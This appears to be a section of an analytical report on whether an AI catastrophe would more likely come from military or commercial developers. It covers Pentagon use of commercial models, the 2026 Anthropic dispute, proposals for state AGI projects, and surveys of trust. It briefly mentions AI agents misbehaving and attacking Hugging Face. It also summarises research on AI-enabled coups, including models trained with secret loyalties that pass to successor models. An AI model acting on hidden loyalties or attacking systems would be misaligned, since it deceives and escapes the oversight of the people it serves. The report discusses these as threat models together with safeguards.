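Neither record comes close to showing the r of 19 to 99 that would make a military origin more likely under the strict definition. If company models adapted for military use also count, the required r is only about 2 to 9. The Patriot shootdowns make an r of that size believable for AI that controls weapons or nuclear warnings, where a mistake can kill people before anyone has time to question it. There is no comparable reason to expect an r far above 1 for a model that analyses documents at a military headquarters.

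## Military use of commercial models and proposals for state control

A third view is that a company will build the system and a government will make it dangerous by connecting it to weapons or taking it over. This fits current American practice better than a purely military or purely commercial origin, because the Pentagon mostly uses frontier models that companies trained for other customers. Whether such a catastrophe would count as military depends largely on who controlled the system. The Pentagon and Anthropic fought in court over that control in 2026.

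### How the Pentagon gets frontier models

Some commercial models reach American forces inside another contractor's software. Project Maven began in 2017 to find objects automatically in drone video. Its successor, the Maven Smart System, combines intelligence from many sources, shows commanders what is happening on a battlefield and helps them choose targets. The software company Palantir built it, and *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) describes it as the Pentagon's flagship AI platform. While Maven used Claude, anyone investigating a bad strike would have had to examine Anthropic, Palantir and the military users.

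Other models reach the forces through GenAI.mil, a portal for more than three million soldiers, civilian staff and contractors that the Pentagon launched in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT and the Grok models joined in August 2026, and that the portal's versions may handle sensitive but unclassified data. The Pentagon expects staff to use ChatGPT for planning, policy, logistics and administration, including filling in travel forms. The number of people using GenAI.mil is a poor measure of military danger because errors in tasks like travel forms are not deadly.

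One office runs both programmes. MeriTalk's *DoD Moves CDAO Under Research, Engineering Arm* reports that the Pentagon formed this office, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, in late 2021 by merging several bodies, including Maven. On 13 November 2026 the Pentagon renamed it the Super Intelligence Office, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence". The office kept its mission, and The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reports that its programmes and partnerships continue under the same rules on security, purchasing and responsible use. The new name is not evidence that the Pentagon has a superintelligence or is building one.

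The office's redesigned website now names only two officials, and Pentagon spokespeople would not tell Vincent who was running Maven. This reduced openness will make it even harder to count the commercial models that armed forces have adapted.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic was an early supplier. The Pentagon began using Claude in 2024, according to a court order that appears in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* reports that the two signed a $200 million contract in July 2025. Talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil broke down that September. According to Anthropic's account, summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Pentagon insisted on "all lawful uses",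 and Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, made the demand general policy. In an AI strategy memo, he told officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services within 180 days.

On 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive publicly refused to drop the two limits. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) gave a different reason for each. Amodei opposed domestic mass surveillance on principle and argued that the law had fallen behind the technology. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. His main objection to fully autonomous weapons was that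 current models are too unreliable. He thought such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, and said the Pentagon had not accepted his offer of joint research to make the models more reliable. Better models could therefore make the weapons limit unnecessary, but not the surveillance limit.

Amodei wrote that the Pentagon had threatened to remove Claude from its systems, to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and to invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. He noted that the last two threats contradict each other, since the Pentagon would be treating Claude as both dangerous and essential.

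Hegseth applied the label in early March under two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) interpreted the order as covering only customers' use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. Even so, CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports that Anthropic has said the label cost it billions of dollars in lost business, so other AI companies can see that refusing the Pentagon can be expensive.

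The courts reached opposite results. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in March, and in August she found that the designation in her case violated the company's freedom of speech. In the other case, the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit declined in April to suspend the second designation. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial management of how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

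At the hearing in May, two of the three judges worried about the technology itself. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas calling the model "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao calling it "a fundamental black box". The third, Karen LeCraft Henderson, saw "a spectacular overreach by the government". On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it from performing tasks the Pentagon considered authorised. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the law applies to what a supplier does, regardless of why.

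Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that this reading would turn a law against hostile foreigners into one that covers every government contractor. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. In late November the designation upheld in September still stood. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports a CNBC interview in which Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities". He complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, restrictions much broader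 than the two limits Amodei had described.

The case matters to the question of origin because it concerns who sets a system's goals. Anthropic shared that role with the Pentagon while it kept its limits. Under an "any lawful use" contract, the military alone decides what the system is for. A disaster caused by the military's instructions would then be easier to call military in origin, though one caused by a hidden flaw from training would still be commercial.

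It is less clear which arrangement is safer. A supplier's refusal can stop a reckless but legal use. But a model that unexpectedly refuses an instruction during a missile attack could get people killed, which is close to what the judges feared. One company's refusal may also just lead the Pentagon to use another model, since Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok are available.

### Speed against caution

Hegseth's memo, the Department of War's (2026) *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, is the source of the instruction Scott Sullivan quoted, to treat slowness as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". Hegseth did not define alignment. On a charitable reading, he meant only that armies always fight with imperfect equipment and that waiting for better equipment also leads to deaths.

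The memo's practical orders support a harsher reading. Hegseth asked for monthly figures on how fast the main projects deployed AI, but set no equivalent measure for accidents or unintended behaviour. He listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove where they slowed experiments. A new board can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. He also wanted the latest models in service within 30 days of their public release. OpenAI's agents had begun misbehaving in the company's own research systems more than two months before they attacked Hugging Face, so 30 days leaves little time to find a new model's worst behaviour. One project, Agent Network, will develop agents for everything from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", the steps between finding a target and striking it. The public memo is incomplete because classified annexes cover other projects.

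The main American rule on autonomous weapons is more cautious. The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive requires realistic testing, and senior officials must approve most such weapons before development begins and again before forces use them. The deputy secretary can waive this review for urgent military need. The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each strike.

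The directive exempts cyber capabilities, so it would not cover the military cyber agents that Dubber and Lazar considered the most urgent threat. Its senior review also doesn't apply to software that only recommends targets to a person, even if that person has just 20 seconds to check each one.

Hegseth's memo does not mention Directive 3000.09, and the two can coexist. The Pentagon could install a new chatbot within a month and still spend years testing an autonomous missile. But the directive is a department policy, not a statute, so its protection depends on officials, and Hegseth has told them to move quickly and to bring existing AI policy into line with his memo.

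On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced Autonomous Warfare Command, which will have a strong interest in getting such weapons into service. According to The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026), it will build and provide autonomous and robotic capabilities across the armed forces under a four-star officer. The last new American command was Space Command, in 2019. Yeni Şafak's *US defense chief creates four-star Autonomous Warfare Command* reports that two interim leaders will guide the new command for its first year and that it will have powers similar to those of a separate armed service. The command could bring together people who know how to test autonomous systems, and it could also press for their rapid use, but it is too new to have a record of either. Its drones would add little to q under the strict definition, but it could raise r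 by giving commercial models more routes into weapons.

### Supervision, contracting and nationalisation

Closer ties between governments and AI companies differ in who owns a model and who directs it, though people often describe them all as steps towards nationalisation. Under supervision, a company still owns and directs its model, and the state or an auditor checks its work. Under contracting, the state pays for a product or service. Under nationalisation, the state owns the company or its models and can therefore direct development.

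The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is a weak form of supervision. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Anthropic was one of the six companies that signed, four days after its defeat in the D.C. Circuit. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Trump later formed a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*, the force's members include Emil Michael, who also oversees the Pentagon's Super Intelligence Office.

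The Genesis Mission is harder to classify. Trump launched it in November 2025 and compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. It directs the Department of Energy to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers, federal scientific data and AI models into a research platform, with companies as partners. It does not take over any AI developer, and its stated purpose is mostly scientific. However, the department also maintains the country's nuclear weapons, and Hegseth told the Pentagon to use the platform. Part of the Genesis Mission could therefore become a military programme without changing owner.

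| Arrangement | Who owns the model | Who sets its goals | Likely label for a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision, as in the White House accord | A company | The company, subject to checks | Commercial |
| Buying access, as on GenAI.mil | A company | The company in training, the military in use | Mixed |
| A state science programme, such as the Genesis Mission | The state or its partners | Civilian officials and scientists | Civilian, unless a defence body directs the work |
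| Compulsion, as threatened against Anthropic | A company | The state overrides the company's limits | Mixed, but closer to military |
| A contract to develop a system for a defence body | The state or a contractor | The defence body | Military |
| Nationalisation under a defence body | The state | The defence body | Military |

### Plans for a national AGI project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known forecast of state control in "The Project", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected the US government to be running some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought this could happen without literal nationalisation. Companies might keep their names and shareholders while working for the state much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, with the main researchers in a secure facility.

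Aschenbrenner starts from the premise that superintelligence would decide the military balance between states. In his view, a company cannot keep such a system's files from a determined foreign intelligence service, so a rival state would probably steal them. He also argues that a private chief executive should not command something more powerful than an army. A government project would have better security and an established chain of command. It could also protect an American lead over China large enough to leave time for safety work when AI progress was fastest. Turchin and Denkenberger's prediction of state seizures rests on a similar premise about the military balance.

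The forecast is half right so far, and its deadline has not passed. Officials have become deeply involved in AI, as he predicted, but they have relied on contracts, threats and voluntary promises.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. It defined AGI as AI that at least matches people in every kind of mental task and surpasses the sharpest human minds. Congress would authorise the executive branch to sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the Pentagon would give their supplies its highest priority rating, which moves an order ahead of others. Despite the comparison to the Manhattan Project, the companies would still own their models. The commission did not say who would specify the product, and whether the programme counted as military would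 depend on that.

In *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (2025), Epoch AI estimated the size of a training run that a national project could carry out. The Apollo moon programme cost about 0.8% of American national income in its most expensive year, a share equal to about $244 billion in 2025. Epoch calculated that if the government spent at that rate and pooled the chips, a training run by the end of 2027 could use about 10,000 times as much computing power as GPT-4's, roughly two years ahead of the existing trend. The project would need the equivalent of about 27 million H100 chips and 7.4 gigawatts of electricity.

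That is more computing power than the whole world had at the end of 2025, and more than 15 times OpenAI's estimated share. But the cost no longer looks extraordinary, because four American companies planned to spend about three times as much on all their capital projects in 2026. A state's main advantage would be its power to pool chips that rival companies now use separately. The estimate covers only the size of a training run, not whether a run of that size would produce AGI.

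### Whether state control would be safer

Supporters of a national project have a good case on security. Intelligence agencies can vet staff, isolate computers from the internet and guard sites with soldiers. These measures are harder for companies, which need to serve customers and recruit quickly. Yet Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, and the NSA lost control of its EternalBlue exploit. A single project would also give foreign agencies one obvious target. Governments could instead help several companies protect themselves, which would provide some of the security benefit without merging them.

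Having fewer projects could also reduce racing, since American companies would no longer have to cut precautions to beat one another, and a single management could pause work without falling behind a domestic rival. But a state project might make the race with China more hostile. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, greater hostility can cancel out the benefit of having fewer teams. *Superintelligence Strategy* warned that a bid for an AI monopoly could provoke rivals to sabotage or attack the project.

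Secrecy would remove some of the checks that have worked so far, such as the outside investigation of OpenAI's agents and AISI's published tests. A classified project might hire equally good testers, but outsiders would not see the findings, and the project's leaders could ignore those findings more easily.

Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, weighed these arguments in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). It found the effects on racing and security uncertain, for much the same reasons. It was more confident that a merger would concentrate power, because when there are several developers, they can limit what any one of them does, and customers and governments can switch suppliers. Forethought tentatively concluded that a single project would probably be worse. That judgement depends on how well a government could control its own project,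 and the risk would be lower in a state with strong courts and an attentive legislature.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), also from Forethought, examined the worst form of concentrated power, an illegal seizure of power by a small group. Such a seizure has always required help from many people, including soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse. If AI could do their work, the group would no longer need their consent.

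Davidson and colleagues described three routes to such a coup. A head of state could commission AI systems that obey only the person in charge and deploy them in the armed forces and civil service. Someone inside a developer could train a secret loyalty into a model, which might pass that loyalty on to successors it helped build. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan a takeover, design weapons or attack computer networks. As the main safeguards, they proposed training AI to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup, auditing models for hidden loyalties, and sharing access to powerful systems among several institutions.

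These routes require AI that can replace most of the people a government depends on, and current systems cannot maintain vehicles, guard buildings or patrol a city without a large human staff. The danger would grow as armed forces automated more of those jobs. A coup might also kill few people, so it would count as a catastrophe only if the new rulers then did great damage to society.

The Anthropic dispute relates to both sides of this problem. Mass surveillance and autonomous weapons would help a president who wanted to keep power illegally, so a company that withholds them limits what he can do. But the judges in the majority feared that a developer could quietly change how a military model behaves, and an insider would need to do the same to plant a secret loyalty. A coup through official orders would have a military origin if the system belonged to the armed forces, while a loyalty planted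 during a company's training would have a commercial origin even if the model later commanded military drones.

### How each arrangement changes q and r

The average hazard of company models in military service can be misleading because a few models may account for most of it. In an example with invented numbers, such models make up 20% of dangerous systems, so a military origin becomes more likely than a civilian one when r exceeds 4. Nine in ten of these models do office work and are no more hazardous than civilian systems. The remaining tenth help run weapons and are 30 times as hazardous. The average r is then (9 × 1 + 30)/10 = 3.9, which makes the chance of a military or mixed origin about 49%. More than three-quarters of that chance comes from the models that help run weapons. Adding another million users to GenAI.mil would therefore matter much less than connecting a few more models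 to targeting systems.

| Scenario | Effect on q | Effect on r | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision makes company models safer | None | Rises, because r compares military systems with civilian ones | Commercial |
| Armed forces use company models for office work | None if strict, higher if mixed systems count | Close to 1 for these models | Mixed |
| Armed forces connect company models to weapons | None if strict, higher if mixed systems count | Probably well above 1 for these models | Mixed, or military if the orders or the connection caused the harm |
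| A defence body merges five American developers and seven others remain | Rises to 1 in 8, or 12.5% | Uncertain | Military if the merged project is at fault |
| Only one military project can cause a catastrophe | Rises to 100% | No longer affects the label | Military |

Whether a catastrophe would be labelled military or commercial is a poor guide to whether state control is a good idea, because state control can raise the chance that a given catastrophe is military while lowering the chance of any catastrophe. If each of 12 civilian developers has an independent 1% chance of causing one, the total risk is 1 − 0.99^12, or about 11.4%, and none of it is military. If a defence body then merges five of them into one project with a 3% risk, and the other seven stay at 1%, the total falls to about 9.6%. With q now 1/8 and r equal to 3, the chance that a given catastrophe has a military origin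 rises from zero to 30%.

The other developers' reaction could reverse that benefit. If the merger frightened them into taking more risks, and each one's chance of causing a catastrophe increased from 1% to 1.5%, the total would rise to about 12.7%, higher than before the merger. Because r would drop to 2, the chance of a military origin would fall to 22%. Most of the danger would come from civilian laboratories trying to catch up with the state project, even though the project had caused the increase.

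## What experts and the public think of each developer

Neither the history of technology nor the record of incidents gives a figure for the hazard ratio, r, so another approach is to ask people how dangerous each developer would be. The closest survey took place at AGI-09, a research conference on AGI in Washington in March 2009. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports that 21 participants imagined the first AGI that could pass the Turing test, meaning that it could pass as human in conversation. They estimated the chance of a "negative-to-humanity" outcome if it came from an open-source project, the US military or a profit-focused private company.

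### The AGI-09 estimates

The answers varied widely. Four of the 21 participants put the chance of a negative outcome above 60% for every developer. Only four gave all three developers the same figure. The other 17 thought the developer made some difference, but they disagreed about which was the most dangerous. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, an independent summary, reports that the full paper found no consensus.

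Part of the disagreement may come from different ideas of what the danger is. Several participants worried more about the AGI itself, and others about the people who would control it. Someone who fears the AGI will care mainly about how careful its developer is, while someone who fears misuse will care more about what the developer wants.

Each participant's answers imply a value of r, the chance of a negative outcome from a military AGI divided by the chance from a company's AGI. Someone who answered 40% for the military and 20% for a company would have an r of 2. Anyone who gave the company more than 60% has an r below about 1.7, even if they were certain that a military AGI would end badly. If the military share, q, is 5% and r is 1.7, the chance of a military origin is only about 8%. The four most pessimistic participants therefore had little reason to expect a military origin unless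 they also expected armed forces to build a large share of dangerous systems.

This calculation treats a negative outcome as a catastrophe, but the participants may not have. One of them expected AGI to eliminate most decently paid jobs. Goertzel and colleagues did not think this was necessarily bad, but someone else could have called it negative for humanity even if nobody died. Also, a system that can pass as human in conversation may not be able to design a pathogen or attack a power grid.

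The scenarios may also have influenced the answers through the conditions they implied. If the US military built the first AGI, a secret crash programme or an arms race probably preceded it. Participants who gave the military a high figure might have been thinking of those conditions rather than how well the military handles technology.

The group was also small and unusual. Eleven participants were academics, including six doctoral students, and two were researchers at major corporations. None was described as working for the armed forces. AI Impacts suggests that people at such a conference are probably more optimistic than most about how soon AGI will arrive. Many are also optimistic about its effects. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-11 survey*, about 85% of the 60 respondents to a similar survey two years later expected AGI to benefit humankind.

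One of the group's other judgements now looks poor. Goertzel and colleagues asked how much sooner AGI would arrive if the field received $100 billion a year, and most participants expected little benefit. Some thought so much money would slow progress by drawing researchers into administration. The academic paper *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) adds that participants were especially sceptical of concentrating the money on a few approaches. Companies have since made much of their progress by spending enormous sums on computing power for a single broad approach, deep learning. The participants could still be right about safety, but this is a reason not to rely heavily on their forecasts.

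The open-source option makes the survey harder to apply to a choice between military and commercial origins. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) give some reasons for preferring open development, although they were building an open-source AGI themselves and admitted that their preference was intuitive. They argue that more people can find flaws in a public design, and that a secret project can fall into the wrong hands if outsiders seize it, someone corrupts its leaders or a member defects. These dangers apply to a company's closed laboratory as much as to a military one, so they have little effect on r.

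Goertzel and Pitt recognised that terrorists could copy an open project, but were somewhat reassured because terrorist groups rarely include people who can turn published research into working technology. This is less reassuring today, because an openly published model can supply some of the missing expertise.

### Who experts expected to build it

In a January 2011 poll, participants at a conference organised by Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute estimated how likely each type of organisation was to be the first to develop human-level machine intelligence. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports 35 responses, from about 41% of those present. Industry, academia and "military/government" were the most common answers, with no statistically significant difference between them. Small groups and open-source projects generally got lower estimates.

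A poll of 35 people could easily miss a real difference, so this result doesn't mean that experts thought the three were equally likely. The "military/government" category is also broader than a military programme, since it would include a project run by a civilian science ministry. One participant pointed out that government AI draws on industry and academia. Sandberg and Bostrom added that the state would presumably take over breakthroughs of strategic interest. Turchin and Denkenberger later made a similar prediction.

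Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to take the results "with a large grain of salt". Nearly all the AI models in recent counts came from companies, and those counts are much better evidence than the 2011 results. They don't prove that the participants were wrong, because the 2011 question was about human-level AI, but they are reason enough for a forecast from 2011 to have little effect on an estimate of q today.

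### Whom Americans and AI researchers trusted

In June 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed a representative sample of 2,000 American adults for the Center for the Governance of AI, then part of the same Oxford institute. Half had at least a fair amount of confidence in university researchers to develop and manage AI in the public interest, and 49% said the same of the US military. Technology companies ranked lower, and Facebook came last.

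Facebook's position may have had little to do with AI. Three months earlier, newspapers had reported that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. That is a good reason not to trust Facebook with personal information, but both this incident and the later experiments on Facebook's feeds are weak evidence that the company's AI would cause a catastrophe.

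In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) asked AI researchers a similar question in autumn 2019. They contacted 3,030 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 524 (17%) answered at least part of the survey. Each respondent rated five randomly chosen organisations on how much they would trust each one to act in the public interest if it could strongly shape advanced AI. The scale ran from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal of trust).

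Scientific associations and international research bodies such as CERN scored above 2. OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft were among the more trusted companies, while researchers, like the public, trusted Facebook least of the American ones. Researchers working in the United States trusted the US military much less than the public did, giving it an average of 0.73, compared with 1.56 from the public on a similar scale. Zhang and Dafoe had asked the public about "confidence" instead of "trust", but this probably doesn't explain such a large gap, since the two groups agreed about Facebook.

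Neither survey tested why the groups differed. One plausible reason is that Americans have long trusted their armed forces more than most other institutions. Many respondents may have favored the military because of its general reputation, without knowing much about its AI.

The public was also more worried than researchers about competition with China. When asked how important it was for companies and governments to manage the risks of that competition, Americans gave an average rating of 2.52 out of 3, while researchers gave 1.77. People who see a dangerous rival abroad have more reason to regard the military as a protector. However, Zhang and colleagues cautioned that researchers might think the risks are real but have given a lower rating because they doubt that companies and governments can do much about them.

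Researchers may also have objected more to what the military does than to how carefully it does it. In the same survey, 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but only 6% strongly opposed work on military logistics. If they had mainly feared that armed forces would lose control of AI, more of them would probably have opposed the logistics work. Military AI was also familiar to them, because more than 3,000 Google employees had signed a petition against Project Maven the year before. Some researchers worked for the technology companies they were rating, which may have made the military look worse by comparison.

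Trust is therefore a weak guide to r. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster thinks r is equally likely to be 1 or 5. She thinks there is an 80% chance that researchers distrust the military if r is 5, and still a 70% chance if r is 1, because many of them dislike weapons work anyway. After learning that they distrust the military, she should raise the probability that r is 5 from 50% to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.7), or about 53%. She might then lower it because the public has confidence in the military.

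These ratings are not evidence about q, because people can trust or distrust a developer whether or not they expect it to build advanced AI. But researchers' attitudes could change q by affecting who is willing to work for the military. In the 2019 survey, 31% of respondents said they would resign or threaten to if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons. If even some of them meant it, a defence programme would have more trouble hiring the people it needs to build a frontier model. It could avoid some of this difficulty by adapting a company's finished model.

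### Polls from 2025 and 2026

More recent polls asked different questions, so they cannot show whether trust in either kind of developer has changed since 2018. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025 and found that 52.1% supported industry funding for AI research and 46.5% supported federal funding.

The survey does not show that Americans trust companies more than the government. Someone who distrusts companies may still want them, rather than taxpayers, to pay for research. Federal funding covers medical studies at universities as well as weapons, and the survey's introduction mentioned both medical and military uses of AI.

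Another question by Eom and colleagues comes closer to measuring trust. In response, 28.9% agreed that generative AI systems are designed to operate in the public's best interest, while about 42% disagreed. Companies make most of these systems, so the answers suggest doubt about companies' motives. But the survey had no similar question about military systems, so it is little help in estimating r.

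Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports telephone interviews with 1,397 American adults from 19 to 23 March 2026. Only 5% thought that the people or organisations leading AI development represented their interests, while 47% thought they did not and 46% said they didn't know enough to say. Among people who said they knew a great deal about AI, 64% felt unrepresented. The question didn't name companies, although most respondents probably had them in mind. Respondents were dissatisfied with the government as well as with business, with 76% saying businesses were not open enough about their use of AI and 74% saying the government was not doing enough to regulate it.

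On military AI, 51% opposed letting the armed forces use AI to select targets and 36% supported it. People were almost evenly split on surveillance for security purposes, with 45% in favour and 44% against. Among people born between 1997 and 2008, 69% opposed AI target selection and 24% supported it, while among those born between 1928 and 1945, 32% opposed it and 47% supported it.

The interviews took place weeks after Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over similar uses became public, but Quinnipiac University gave no earlier figures on these questions to show whether the dispute changed opinions. Unlike Anthropic's limits, the questions didn't specify whether a person would approve each target or whether the surveillance would be of Americans. Some respondents may have imagined a drone that kills without human approval, and others an analyst checking a list of suggested targets.

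The 51% opposition to AI target selection is compatible with the 49% confidence in the military in 2018, because a person can trust the military more than Facebook and still not want software to choose bombing targets. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, thought the answers on military use reflected doubts about both AI and who develops and controls it. In the same poll, 76% said they could trust information from AI only some of the time or hardly ever. If people oppose AI targeting because they think AI makes too many mistakes, their concern applies to commercial systems too. Their opposition would then be evidence that they consider targeting a dangerous use of AI, but not that they think the military would handle the technology worse than a company would.
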